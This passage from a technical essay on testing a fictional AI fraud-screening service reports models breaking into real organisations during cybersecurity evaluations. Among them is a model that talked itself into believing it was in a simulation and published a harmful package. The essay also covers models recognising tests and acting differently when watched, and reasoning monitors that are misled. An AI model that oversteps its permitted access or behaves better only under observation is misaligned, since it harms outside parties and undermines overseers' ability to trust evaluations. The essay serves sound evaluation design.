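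| Varied: different ages, sizes, trades and payment methods | A mixture of the above | Fraudsters in general, if the mixture resembles theirs |

Suppose 70% of fraudulent requests come from new accounts, where Marlow misses 5%, and 30% from old accounts, where it misses 15%. The overall miss rate is

$$0.7 \times 5\% + 0.3 \times 15\% = 8\%$$

An evaluator will report 5% using only fresh accounts and 15% using only aged ones. To estimate the overall rate directly, the evaluator would send 140 requests from fresh accounts and 60 from aged ones. This mix has to match the accounts fraudsters use, not those of customers in general, most of whom may have been with Marlow for years.

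The operator knows these proportions mainly from the fraud it has caught, which under-represents the accounts whose fraud it misses most often. In this example, old accounts send 30% of the fraudulent requests but only about 28% of the ones Marlow catches. The difference is small, but it would be much larger if Marlow rarely caught fraud from old accounts. Reporting the results for fresh and aged accounts separately lets a reader recombine them using a better estimate of the proportions, if one appears.

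Aged accounts take work to maintain because the evaluator has to use them. Changing the creation date in Marlow's database would produce a four-year-old account with no old emails, and no real customer has an account like that. With Marlow's limit of five alerts, 60 requests from aged accounts would use up about 11 accounts. If the evaluator runs the test every three months and ages each account for six months, it must keep about 22 accounts in ordinary use at any time. A program could use the accounts, much as Meta's simulated users post and exchange messages, but an account that sends one polite email at nine o'clock every morning may itself look suspicious.

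Borrowing a real customer's old account would provide a genuine history, but the test could expose that customer's files and lead Marlow to suspend a working business. The evaluator also has to avoid accidental links between test accounts. If several share a payment card and Marlow suspends every account connected to a suspended one, the later accounts will close before they have sent much. That would be a good test of whether Marlow can detect a fraudster who reuses a card, but it would underestimate the success of a fraudster who uses a different card for each account.

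### When the effects reach outsiders

A sink protects people outside Marlow only from actions that pass through it. A wrong assumption about such a barrier can cause serious harm, as recent failures in a different kind of test show. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations in an environment built by the contractor Irregular. The models had live internet access that the tests were not supposed to provide.

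These were capability tests run in what should have been a sealed sandbox, rather than from a tenant of a live service. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the usual safeguards. Anthropic's evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data. This separation protected customers as intended, but it did not protect the organisations outside.

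Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. The original search had missed some of the runs with internet access, so the company searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity.

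OpenAI (2026) disclosed one incident on 4 August, in which a model exploited a real website, apparently misidentifying it as part of the exercise. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a similar incident with one of its models on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May, which Google confirmed on 18 September. Gemini stopped each time after identifying the target as a real company.

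In several of these cases, the fictional company had the name of a real one. According to CTech, Irregular traced all the incidents to a single evaluation scenario in which, through human error, the invented company's name matched an existing internet domain. Anthropic's July report doesn't fit this explanation, because it describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. The Record quotes a critic who objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. The nine incidents the companies disclosed are not independent failures of isolation, since one contractor's mistake affected four developers, none of which discovered it in time.

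### How belief in a simulation affected the models

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. OpenAI's models had also been told that they were offline. A model that believed this could conclude that every system it reached was part of the exercise and that nobody would be harmed.

In July, Anthropic thought this largely explained what had happened, though its three models had behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but continued, assuming it was part of the task. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a harmful software package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped.

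By September, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. In one of several tests of Mythos 5's explanation, the company's researchers had shown separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

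The researchers also replayed the incident from points shortly before the harmful actions and changed the evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. When a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

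Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch also worked, but the effect faded within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic therefore attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the false information in the prompt. The replays have weaknesses, since they began with transcripts in which the model was already pursuing the task aggressively, and other models graded most of the outcomes. They also cast doubt on the more reassuring case, because the research model that stopped during the real incident continued its attack in most replays.

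In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

An evaluator who sends all of Marlow's emails to a sink has a similar problem. If the model infers that the suppliers are invented, it may conclude that a fake bank notice can't hurt anyone and write one it would refuse to write for a real office. The test would then overstate the miss rate. A safety control that reads the model's reasoning could be affected in the same way. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that read the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the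 model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In Marlow's test tenant that reasoning would be correct, and the monitor might let through something it would stop for a customer.

### What carries over to a test tenant

A test tenant with its production safeguards on should be safer than these evaluations. Anthropic later tested its safeguards on records of the three incidents it reported in July. It found that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. But people outside the tenant still need protection from requests that get past these safeguards.

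A test tenant is more exposed in another respect, because Marlow needs an internet connection to do its job, whereas Irregular's environment was supposed to have none. The operator has to put a sink on every outgoing channel, and the list of channels changes. Suppose Marlow gains a calendar tool, and the model puts the fake bank notice into a calendar invitation and sends it to forty addresses. The email sink would not intercept the invitation, even if it were working correctly. A safer default is to block every outgoing connection from the test tenant except those to sinks or approved destinations, although tests then can't cover new tools until someone has built sinks for them.

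Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Marlow's evaluator can do this by running a harmless test of every other outgoing tool, like the one for email. Reading the configuration file would be quicker but would miss any connection not listed there.

The evaluator should also own every invented domain in the joinery firm's address book, and confirm before each test that no registration has lapsed, so that a message that escapes the sink still reaches only the evaluator. Domains reserved for documentation, such as example.com, would keep mail away from real suppliers too, but a model can easily recognise them.

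Anthropic asks partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that the model has no access. If the claim is false, the model can misinterpret what it finds. Neither wording suits a test tenant, because customers' prompts contain no such sentence and adding one would create a special evaluation mode. The network and the sinks therefore have to enforce the boundary without the model's cooperation.

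A broken sink can cause an agent to go out of bounds. Anthropic warns that agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible, and it asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution. If Marlow's email sink keeps returning errors, the model may try to reach the suppliers through a web form or a shared document. The evaluator should send a harmless email through the sink before each batch and stop the test if it doesn't return a normal receipt. Some errors belong in the test because the real mail server would return them. When the test includes these errors, the alternative routes need their own sinks.

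The parties also have to agree who is responsible for each barrier. Sabin cites a source familiar with the matter who says the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. For Marlow, a written agreement could make the evaluator responsible for the domains, the operator's engineers for the sinks, and one named person for stopping the test.

That person needs to learn about an escape while it is happening. The AI Security Institute's separate evaluation, which intentionally allowed internet access, started on 25 July, and monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the Institute contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. Marlow could shorten such a delay with an alarm that goes off as soon as the test tenant tries to open a connection outside the approved list. The alarm may read the test marker because it doesn't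 decide whether a request is harmful. It should notify the evaluator and the person who can stop the test, but not the staff who review Marlow's fraud alerts, since that would reveal which account is the test.

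## How a model recognises a test it was not told about

The test marker never enters the context of Marlow's model, but the request, the joinery firm's files and the tool outputs do, and any of these can look artificial.

### What gives a test away

The wording may resemble an exam, as when a supposed office manager asks Marlow which of four emails an assistant should refuse to send. Names may look invented, as "Test Supplier 1" does, but a list of forty suppliers with no duplicates or spelling mistakes would look odd too. Tools may contradict each other. If the address book shows that the firm has bought timber from a supplier since 2022, but the mailbox contains no message from that supplier, one of the two records is probably made up. An obstacle may also look planted, such as a memo headed "Never ask suppliers for passwords" that the model opens just before it writes an email asking for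 passwords.

OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Even if one generation of models doesn't recognise a test environment, such as a simulated mailbox, the next one might.

The cue that gave a test away is hard to identify. Igor Ivanov, a researcher who designs alignment tests, has asked models why a prompt looked like an evaluation, and got completely different reasons when he asked again. He describes these observations as unstructured, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's own explanation.

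Changing one feature of a prompt while keeping the others fixed gives better evidence. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models, which anyone can download and inspect. They first asked each model to sort 500 chat conversations into tests and ordinary use. They scored the answers using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance.

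The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so some prompts from ordinary use looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, about what guessing would score. They had been relying on format, and they labelled almost any prompt that looked like a benchmark question as a test, whatever its purpose.

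If Marlow ran on one of these models, the evaluator could hide a test by rewriting the exam question as a message from a hurried office manager. But all 37 models are fairly small, and a more capable model may still recognise the test from other clues, such as the absence of any replies from the office manager's suppliers.

### Four ways to measure recognition

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in four main ways, and a model can score high on one and low on another.

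| Measurement | How it would work for Marlow | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to classify a transcript | Show the model a finished conversation and ask whether it was a test | Whether the model recognised the test while it was answering |
| Reading its stated reasoning | Search the reasoning the model writes out for remarks such as "this looks like a test" | Recognition that the model doesn't write down |
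| Probing its internal activations | Look for a pattern in the numbers the model calculates as it reads the request | Whether the pattern has any effect on the answer |
| Observing changed behaviour | Send the same request with and without signs of a test and compare the refusals | Recognition that changes nothing, and the reason for any change |

### Asking the model

The most developed test of the first kind comes from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. The authors include researchers at the AI Security Institute. Their procedure has five steps:

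1. Collect transcripts of tests and of real use. The researchers used 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including both chats and longer sessions in which a model used tools.
2. Add a question with two possible answers to the end of each transcript. One of the 20 questions asks whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance.
3. Use a fifth of the transcripts to find the set of up to five questions that works best for the model under study.
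4. Calculate a score for each transcript from the answers to these questions.
5. Calculate the AUROC from the scores.

With K questions, the score for a transcript τ is

$$P(\text{eval})(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where v_k is 1 if the model answers "evaluation" to question k and 0 if it answers "deployment". A transcript that four of five questions identify as a test therefore scores 0.8.

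Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. The study doesn't cover models released later in 2026, but the trend suggests they would do at least as well.

The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, one for software and one for professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive for the interaction, but it scored above 0.89 on the same transcripts when asked about the interaction's origin. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a realistic task can have a practical purpose and still come from a test set. But an evaluator who asked only one of the questions would misjudge what the model can recognise.

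Li and colleagues also found that about 11% of the variation in the scores of real-use transcripts came from which model had written the replies. All the models in this part of the study rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect remained even when the model under study rewrote up to nine of the final messages. If Marlow's evaluator compared test transcripts by Marlow's model with public transcripts by another model, the result would partly reflect writing style. Both sets should come from the same model or at least the same family.

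The researchers treat their score as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked. The question itself may also make the model suspicious. If it raises suspicion equally for every transcript, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the effect may be uneven.

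### Reading and probing

Without being prompted, a model can show in its written reasoning that it recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the rate for one frontier model was so high that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of its alignment.

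A low rate is less informative. In the Apollo study, models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned evaluation less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of being evaluated. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes awareness that appears in the written reasoning from awareness that doesn't, which researchers can study through the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each stage of processing a text.

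Heidari and colleagues measured both kinds in six open models. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first, and averaging over the pairs, gives a direction inside the model:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

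For each new prompt, the researchers calculated how far the model's activations pointed in this direction. A low value meant the model was processing the prompt more like one from an evaluator. At the best stage of processing, this value separated test prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. The two sets of prompts came from different sources, so differences in format may have made them easier to separate.

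Each model answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, and in every model at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal measurement also poorly predicted which prompts would lead the models to remark on being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction.

Yet the two are connected. When the researchers steered a model by pushing its activations towards the evaluator side, it mentioned evaluation more often. So if Marlow's evaluator finds no remarks about tests in the written reasoning, that is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing. An outside evaluator usually has no access to a commercial model's activations and can't check whether it noticed.

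### Recognition and behaviour can come apart

A model may recognise every test and still treat it like any other request. Nayan and colleagues checked whether signs of a test change behaviour by adding different sentences to 200 harmful requests and giving them to 35 of their models.

The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when a sentence said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when a sentence instead said that the situation was real. The models may have become more careful when anything suggested that the answer mattered, whether or not it suggested a test. Results for harmless control prompts barely changed, so faults in the experiment are unlikely to explain these differences.

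Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect on a few models. It raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B, though the average across all models barely changed. Of 140 combinations of model and added sentence, 21 differed significantly from the plain request. When the researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords instead of having another model read the answers, only one combination differed significantly.

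The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused 16.5% of tasks presented as real and 10.7% of the same tasks presented as hypothetical. Its compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. For Marlow, an ambiguous answer that sends no email doesn't count as a miss.

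Nayan and colleagues also compared their measures of evaluation awareness across models. Only one of 15 correlations was significant, the one between how well a model detected tests and how it responded to the added sentences. They conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts safety in real use, and their data support this, at least for small open models. They also describe test results as optimistic, meaning that models are less safe in real use than in tests, but this does not hold everywhere.

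### When a test made models look worse

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction in a study published on 3 November 2026. OpenAI's post on measuring alignment summarises the study, and the news site Infobae gives the details.

Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" with how the same models behaved in similar situations in real use. The real-use data came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

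The models often recognised the test. In their reasoning, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But noticing the test mattered less than what they thought it was testing. The models succeeded in 46.1% of test attempts overall, and in 61.3% of those where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file.

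The mistake is understandable because a warning in a file and an injected instruction are both text that tells the model to change what it is doing. But the model should obey the warning and ignore the injection, so a model that ignores a warning because it is trying to pass an injection test will fail a test of whether it heeds warnings. OpenAI defines metagaming broadly enough to cover such cases, since a model can reason incorrectly about how it is graded.

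The same could happen to Marlow. Suppose the joinery firm's files include a note from the bank saying that it never asks for passwords by email. If the model classifies the test as one about fraud, it will treat the note as a reason to refuse. If it classifies the test as one about ignoring stray instructions in files, it may disregard the note and write the email.

Wrong guesses probably explain only part of the gap. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, overall success would have risen by about 15 points. That is more than the smallest gap between test and real use but less than half of the largest. The guesses also may not have caused the difference, because the cases where a model guessed wrongly may have been harder in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few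 for firm conclusions.

According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production. An operator could therefore use a test like this to choose between two models, even though its percentages would be wrong as estimates of real behaviour.

### When a test made models look better

The more familiar worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises that someone is watching. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations found this model much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and that it appeared to behave better as a result.

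*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an environment that offers a model a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with the added line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

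The line told the model about the test, so the experiment measured how the model responded to being told, not whether it could work this out. But other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 may also recognise honeypots on its own. It almost never cheated in most environments of the author's benchmark, but it did exploit a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and differs mainly in how rarely it falls for honeypots.

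The author calls these results very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and because the runs were expensive, the author tried only the added line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. The post originally described the model as "very, very paranoid", but after a comment by another forum user, Tim Hua, the author changed the title and became less sure of that description. The fall from 34% to 7% is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from testing one line in one environment.

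Evaluation awareness can thus bias a result in either direction, and opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose Marlow's true miss rate is 8%. If the model interprets half the test requests as a fraud test and misses 2% of them, and interprets the other half as a test of obedience and misses 14%, the evaluator will measure 8%. That figure is correct only by coincidence, and a small change to the prompts could raise or lower it.

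### Does mentioning the test matter?

Some evidence suggests that a model's remarks about being tested have little influence on what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who added such remarks to the reasoning of open models or removed them. The models' answers changed only slightly, if at all.

By contrast, Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that similar changes to a model's reasoning altered how often it took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering models' internal awareness of tests also changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change depended on the model. The effect may be real in some models and tasks and negligible in others.

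Aranguri and Bloom also found that models that mention tests tend to behave more safely. This doesn't show that the remarks cause the safer behaviour. A blatant request for a fake bank notice might by itself lead Marlow's model both to write "this may be a test" and to refuse.

An evaluator can't correct a result by discarding every run in which the model mentioned a test. Suppose a model misses 16 of 200 fraudulent requests, and the evaluator discards 100 runs that include most of the blatant requests but only one of the misses. The miss rate rises from 8% to 15%. The new rate may be closer to the true rate or further from it, because discarding those runs also removed most of the easy cases. Reporting how often the model mentioned a test, along with the miss rates for runs with and without a mention, is more informative.

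### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to build tests from real material. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic uses scenarios based on real internal transcripts and supported by realistic infrastructure. OpenAI's simulated deployments also start from real material, and a model classified only about 5% of them as evaluations, compared with about 99% or more of traditional tests.

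For Marlow, the evaluator could avoid exam-like wording by taking fraud that the operator has already caught, replacing the names and details, and sending it from the test tenant. But fraud that Marlow has caught is probably easier to catch than the fraud it missed, so realistic requests can still give a miss rate that is too low.

Realistic tools are harder to provide. OpenAI warns that a task from real use can still look artificial if the simulated tools contradict each other. An invented email archive has to match the invented address book, invoices and calendar, and each new file adds a chance of contradiction. Ivanov has found that chat tests are much easier to make realistic than agent tests, and that text-only agent tests are easier than those in which the agent uses the internet or a computer screen.

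Revising a scenario may also remove only the signs that the evaluator can see. Developers might revise it until the model stops mentioning tests in its reasoning. Ivanov reports that the realism measures in Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models, work well by this standard, but that models still recognised the evaluation when he asked them to classify the resulting transcripts. An evaluator should therefore keep one measurement out of the revision process and use it only to check the finished scenario.

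Another approach is to make the test less realistic on purpose. Marlow's evaluator could send the same 200 requests twice, once from an account with a convincing mailbox and once from an account full of names like "Test Supplier 1". If 16 get through from the convincing account and 4 from the other, signs of a test clearly affect the result, and they may still affect the convincing version to a lesser degree. If about 16 get through both times, either the signs make no difference or the model recognised both versions as tests. When Ivanov degraded his own benchmark in this way, the models' behaviour didn't change, but he notes that a similar study found that it did.

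Researchers can also try to suppress recognition inside the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add programming notes called type hints only when it was being evaluated. Steering its activations towards ordinary use made it add fewer type hints. This is useful for research because the developers knew which behaviour to look for. In a test of Marlow, however, steering would put the model in a special evaluation mode, since customers use it without steering.

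The strongest check is to compare test results with behaviour in production, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This comparison can reveal a gap whether or not the model mentions a test. But it needs real cases that resemble the test cases, and someone has to find and grade them. Cases that call for respecting a warning are common enough in programming to make this possible. Fake bank notices might be so rare among Marlow's customers that the operator finds only a dozen a year.

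None of these remedies can prove that a model has failed to recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its measurements of this are imperfect. It therefore intends to support its safety claims with other arguments as well.

### What the production path removes

Sending a test through the production request path removes cues that come from the environment and its configuration, because the evaluator doesn't have to imitate either. The evaluator still has to create the content of the request and the account.

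| Cue | Does the production path remove it? | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt or setting used only in tests | Yes | Confirm that nothing in the model's context differs from a customer's |
| Simulated tools that behave oddly | Mostly, because the tools are real up to the sinks | Make the sinks return ordinary receipts and errors |
| An empty mailbox or invented suppliers | No | Use the account for months and give the suppliers a consistent history |
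| Exam-like wording | No | Base the requests on real ones |
| An obstacle that looks planted | No | Copy obstacles from real cases and surround them with ordinary files |
| A request that doesn't fit the account | No | Give each account a plausible reason to make the request |

The last cue, which is easy to overlook, is a run of unrelated harmful requests from one account. A joinery firm that spends six months ordering timber and then asks for a fake bank notice, a forged passport and a computer virus on the same afternoon looks like an evaluator working through a list. Spreading these requests over several accounts makes each one more believable.

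The evaluator can accept some suspicion. Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned evaluation in up to 23.5% of real cases, so some customers also look like testers. As Ivanov argues, it is acceptable for a model to suspect a test during ordinary use if it can't tell the two apart. If Marlow's model is suspicious of 10% of real fraudulent requests and 10% of comparable test requests, real fraudsters encounter the same suspicion, so the test should include it. The result becomes misleading when the two rates differ, or when the model draws different conclusions about what the test is for.

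### Why agents are harder to test than classifiers

Marlow's input classifier reads one prompt and returns a score. It can't open the mailbox and discover that it is empty, or compare the address book with the invoices. It also has no later steps in which to act on a suspicion. An agent that carries out a task over many steps sees far more. If each tool result independently has a 2% chance of containing something that reveals the test, an agent that reads 30 of them will meet at least one such clue with probability

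$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

while a classifier that never receives the tool results will meet none of them.

Classifiers can still respond to the form of a test. If Marlow's engineers trained theirs on fraudulent emails that all followed one template, it might catch an evaluator's emails that use the template and miss a fraudster's that don't. This can happen without the classifier recognising a test, and the evaluator can check for it by rewriting the same requests in different styles. A classifier that is itself a language model and reads whole conversations has more information from which to recognise a test. Li and colleagues found that such a model, when asked, can often identify a test from the transcript alone. But Marlow asks its classifier only whether the text is fraudulent, so recognising a test is less likely to affect its answer.

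The evaluator can therefore test the input classifier with realistic wording alone, and save the aged accounts and consistent mailboxes for tests that involve the agent. Testing controls that come after the agent requires the same care as testing the agent itself. If the model recognises the test and writes a harmless reply, the output classifier will have nothing to catch, and the test won't show whether the classifier would have stopped the fake bank notice.

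## Tests that the operator or its staff do not know about

Marlow's fraud reviewers may know the date of a test even if its model can't recognise one. So may other staff whose decisions are part of the safety controls, such as the on-call engineers who decide what to do when a classifier stops at night, and the abuse team that decides whether a group of suspended accounts belongs to one fraudster. If these people know about a test in advance, it measures how well they work when they are expecting one.

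A test still has some value when reviewers are warned about it. If they know that 20 invented frauds are coming on Tuesday and dismiss six, they are unlikely to do better on an ordinary Tuesday. If they catch all 20, the operator learns that they can catch such frauds, but not how often they usually do. Their manager may also have cancelled leave and put the best people on that shift.

### The guards at Y-12

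The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards defend it in mock attacks, which cost $50,000 to $85,000 each in the early 2000s. To save money, the site simulated most attacks on a computer and checked a few of the simulations with live exercises. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) describes one of these exercises.

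On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and started an inquiry. Two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this affected what they did. The inspectors then watched the simulations themselves and found that a guard who had seen them could recognize from certain events which attack was under way. They concluded that the preview had tainted the results and that nobody should rely on them.

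Nobody knows how many attacks the guards would have lost without the preview. The computer's prediction may have been wrong, and the live exercise was supposed to test it.

The site manager noticed the problem only because he had a prediction to compare with the result. Marlow's operator can make one too. Suppose reviewers normally dismiss 30% of cases like the invented ones. If they judge 20 such cases independently, the chance that they dismiss none is

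$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.08\%$$

so a perfect score would be a reason to ask who knew about the test.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described leaks going back to the mid-1980s. About three weeks before one exercise, managers reportedly told the guards the building, the target and the number of attackers. Other guards described trucks parked in advance as cover, stronger guards swapped in for weaker ones, and batteries removed from the laser equipment that registers a hit. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about 2003. The inspectors found the witnesses credible but had no documents to confirm their accounts. The two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything and said that the guards trained hardest at the site's most vulnerable points, which the exercises also targeted, so innocent training could look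 like a leak.

Some of the alleged tricks required knowing only the date of the exercise. Witnesses said that six or seven extra armed guards would be on stand-by during an exercise, which hiding the target would not have prevented. Wackenhut, the company that employed the guards, later began recording where its guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions. Marlow's evaluator can do something similar by choosing the test date after the manager has published the rota and checking afterwards who worked.

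Wackenhut also helped to plan the tests that its own guards took. The inspectors recommended stronger barriers between planners and guards, but test material leaked again in 2012. After a security breach at Y-12 that July, the Energy Department ordered an inspection that included a test of the guards' knowledge, according to DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). The government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, and it eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates. The email was encrypted, but *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that it didn't specifically tell the recipient to keep the test secret. The guards' supervisors claimed not to have noticed the heading that identified the document as a test key. The inspector general did not believe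 them, and the department had to postpone and rewrite the test, as Oak Ridge Today reported.

### Outsiders with ordinary accounts

Staff can't leak a test that nobody in the company knows about. Journalists, campaigners and regulators run such tests by using a service as its customers do.

Global Witness, a campaign group, submits advertisements that break a platform's rules, records whether the platform approves them, and deletes them before publication. Its *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms' ability* describes a test in which the group submitted 16 ads aimed at Ireland and containing election disinformation to each of TikTok, YouTube and X before the 2024 European elections. TikTok approved all 16, YouTube approved two and X approved none. X also suspended the group's accounts, according to NDTV's *TikTok Fails 'Disinformation Test' Ahead Of European Union Polls*.

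TikTok replied that its systems had correctly identified all 16 ads as violations, but that a human moderator had then approved them by mistake. If so, a test of TikTok's automated systems alone would have found no failures. Global Witness had no logs, so it could neither discover this nor verify it. If one moderator handled all 16 ads, the approvals may reflect a single misunderstanding rather than 16 separate failures.

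Platforms sometimes do well in these tests. Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads* reports that in 2022 TikTok approved 90% of a set of false ads about the US midterm elections, while YouTube rejected them all. Global Witness' *Irish government must hold Big Tech to account* (2023) reports that YouTube and TikTok each approved all ten violently hateful test ads, and Facebook approved eight. But YouTube and TikTok both rejected the prohibited ads that Global Witness submitted before the 2024 British general election. An outsider can't easily tell whether the platforms had improved or had taken more care over Britain.

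Outsiders may also try things that the operator's own testers don't think of. In a November 2024 test, most of the ads TikTok approved were in Irish, and Dublin People (2024) notes that TikTok had no dedicated Irish-language moderators. If Marlow's engineers write all their test emails in English, they won't find a gap like this.

Deleting the ads early leaves the later controls untested. TikTok approved four false ads before the 2024 US election, but told Fortune (2024) that this was only the first stage of moderation and that the ads never ran. In the same test, YouTube approved half the ads but refused to publish them without formal identification, according to Inquirer's *TikTok, FB approve ads with US elections disinfo, study says*. The campaigners could not have found out whether TikTok had a comparable check without risking the public seeing the ads. TikTok itself could have let the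 ads go through every check and diverted them at the moment of publication.

### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used invented identities to apply for subsidised health insurance on the federal marketplace (*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, 2025). They behaved as ordinary applicants would, phoning when the website required it and, in some cases, sending counterfeit documents when it required proof.

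In October 2024, investigators applied to the marketplace under four invented identities, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, and all four got coverage. For 2025 they used 20 invented identities, including the first four. The marketplace approved 19, and 18 still had coverage in September 2025.

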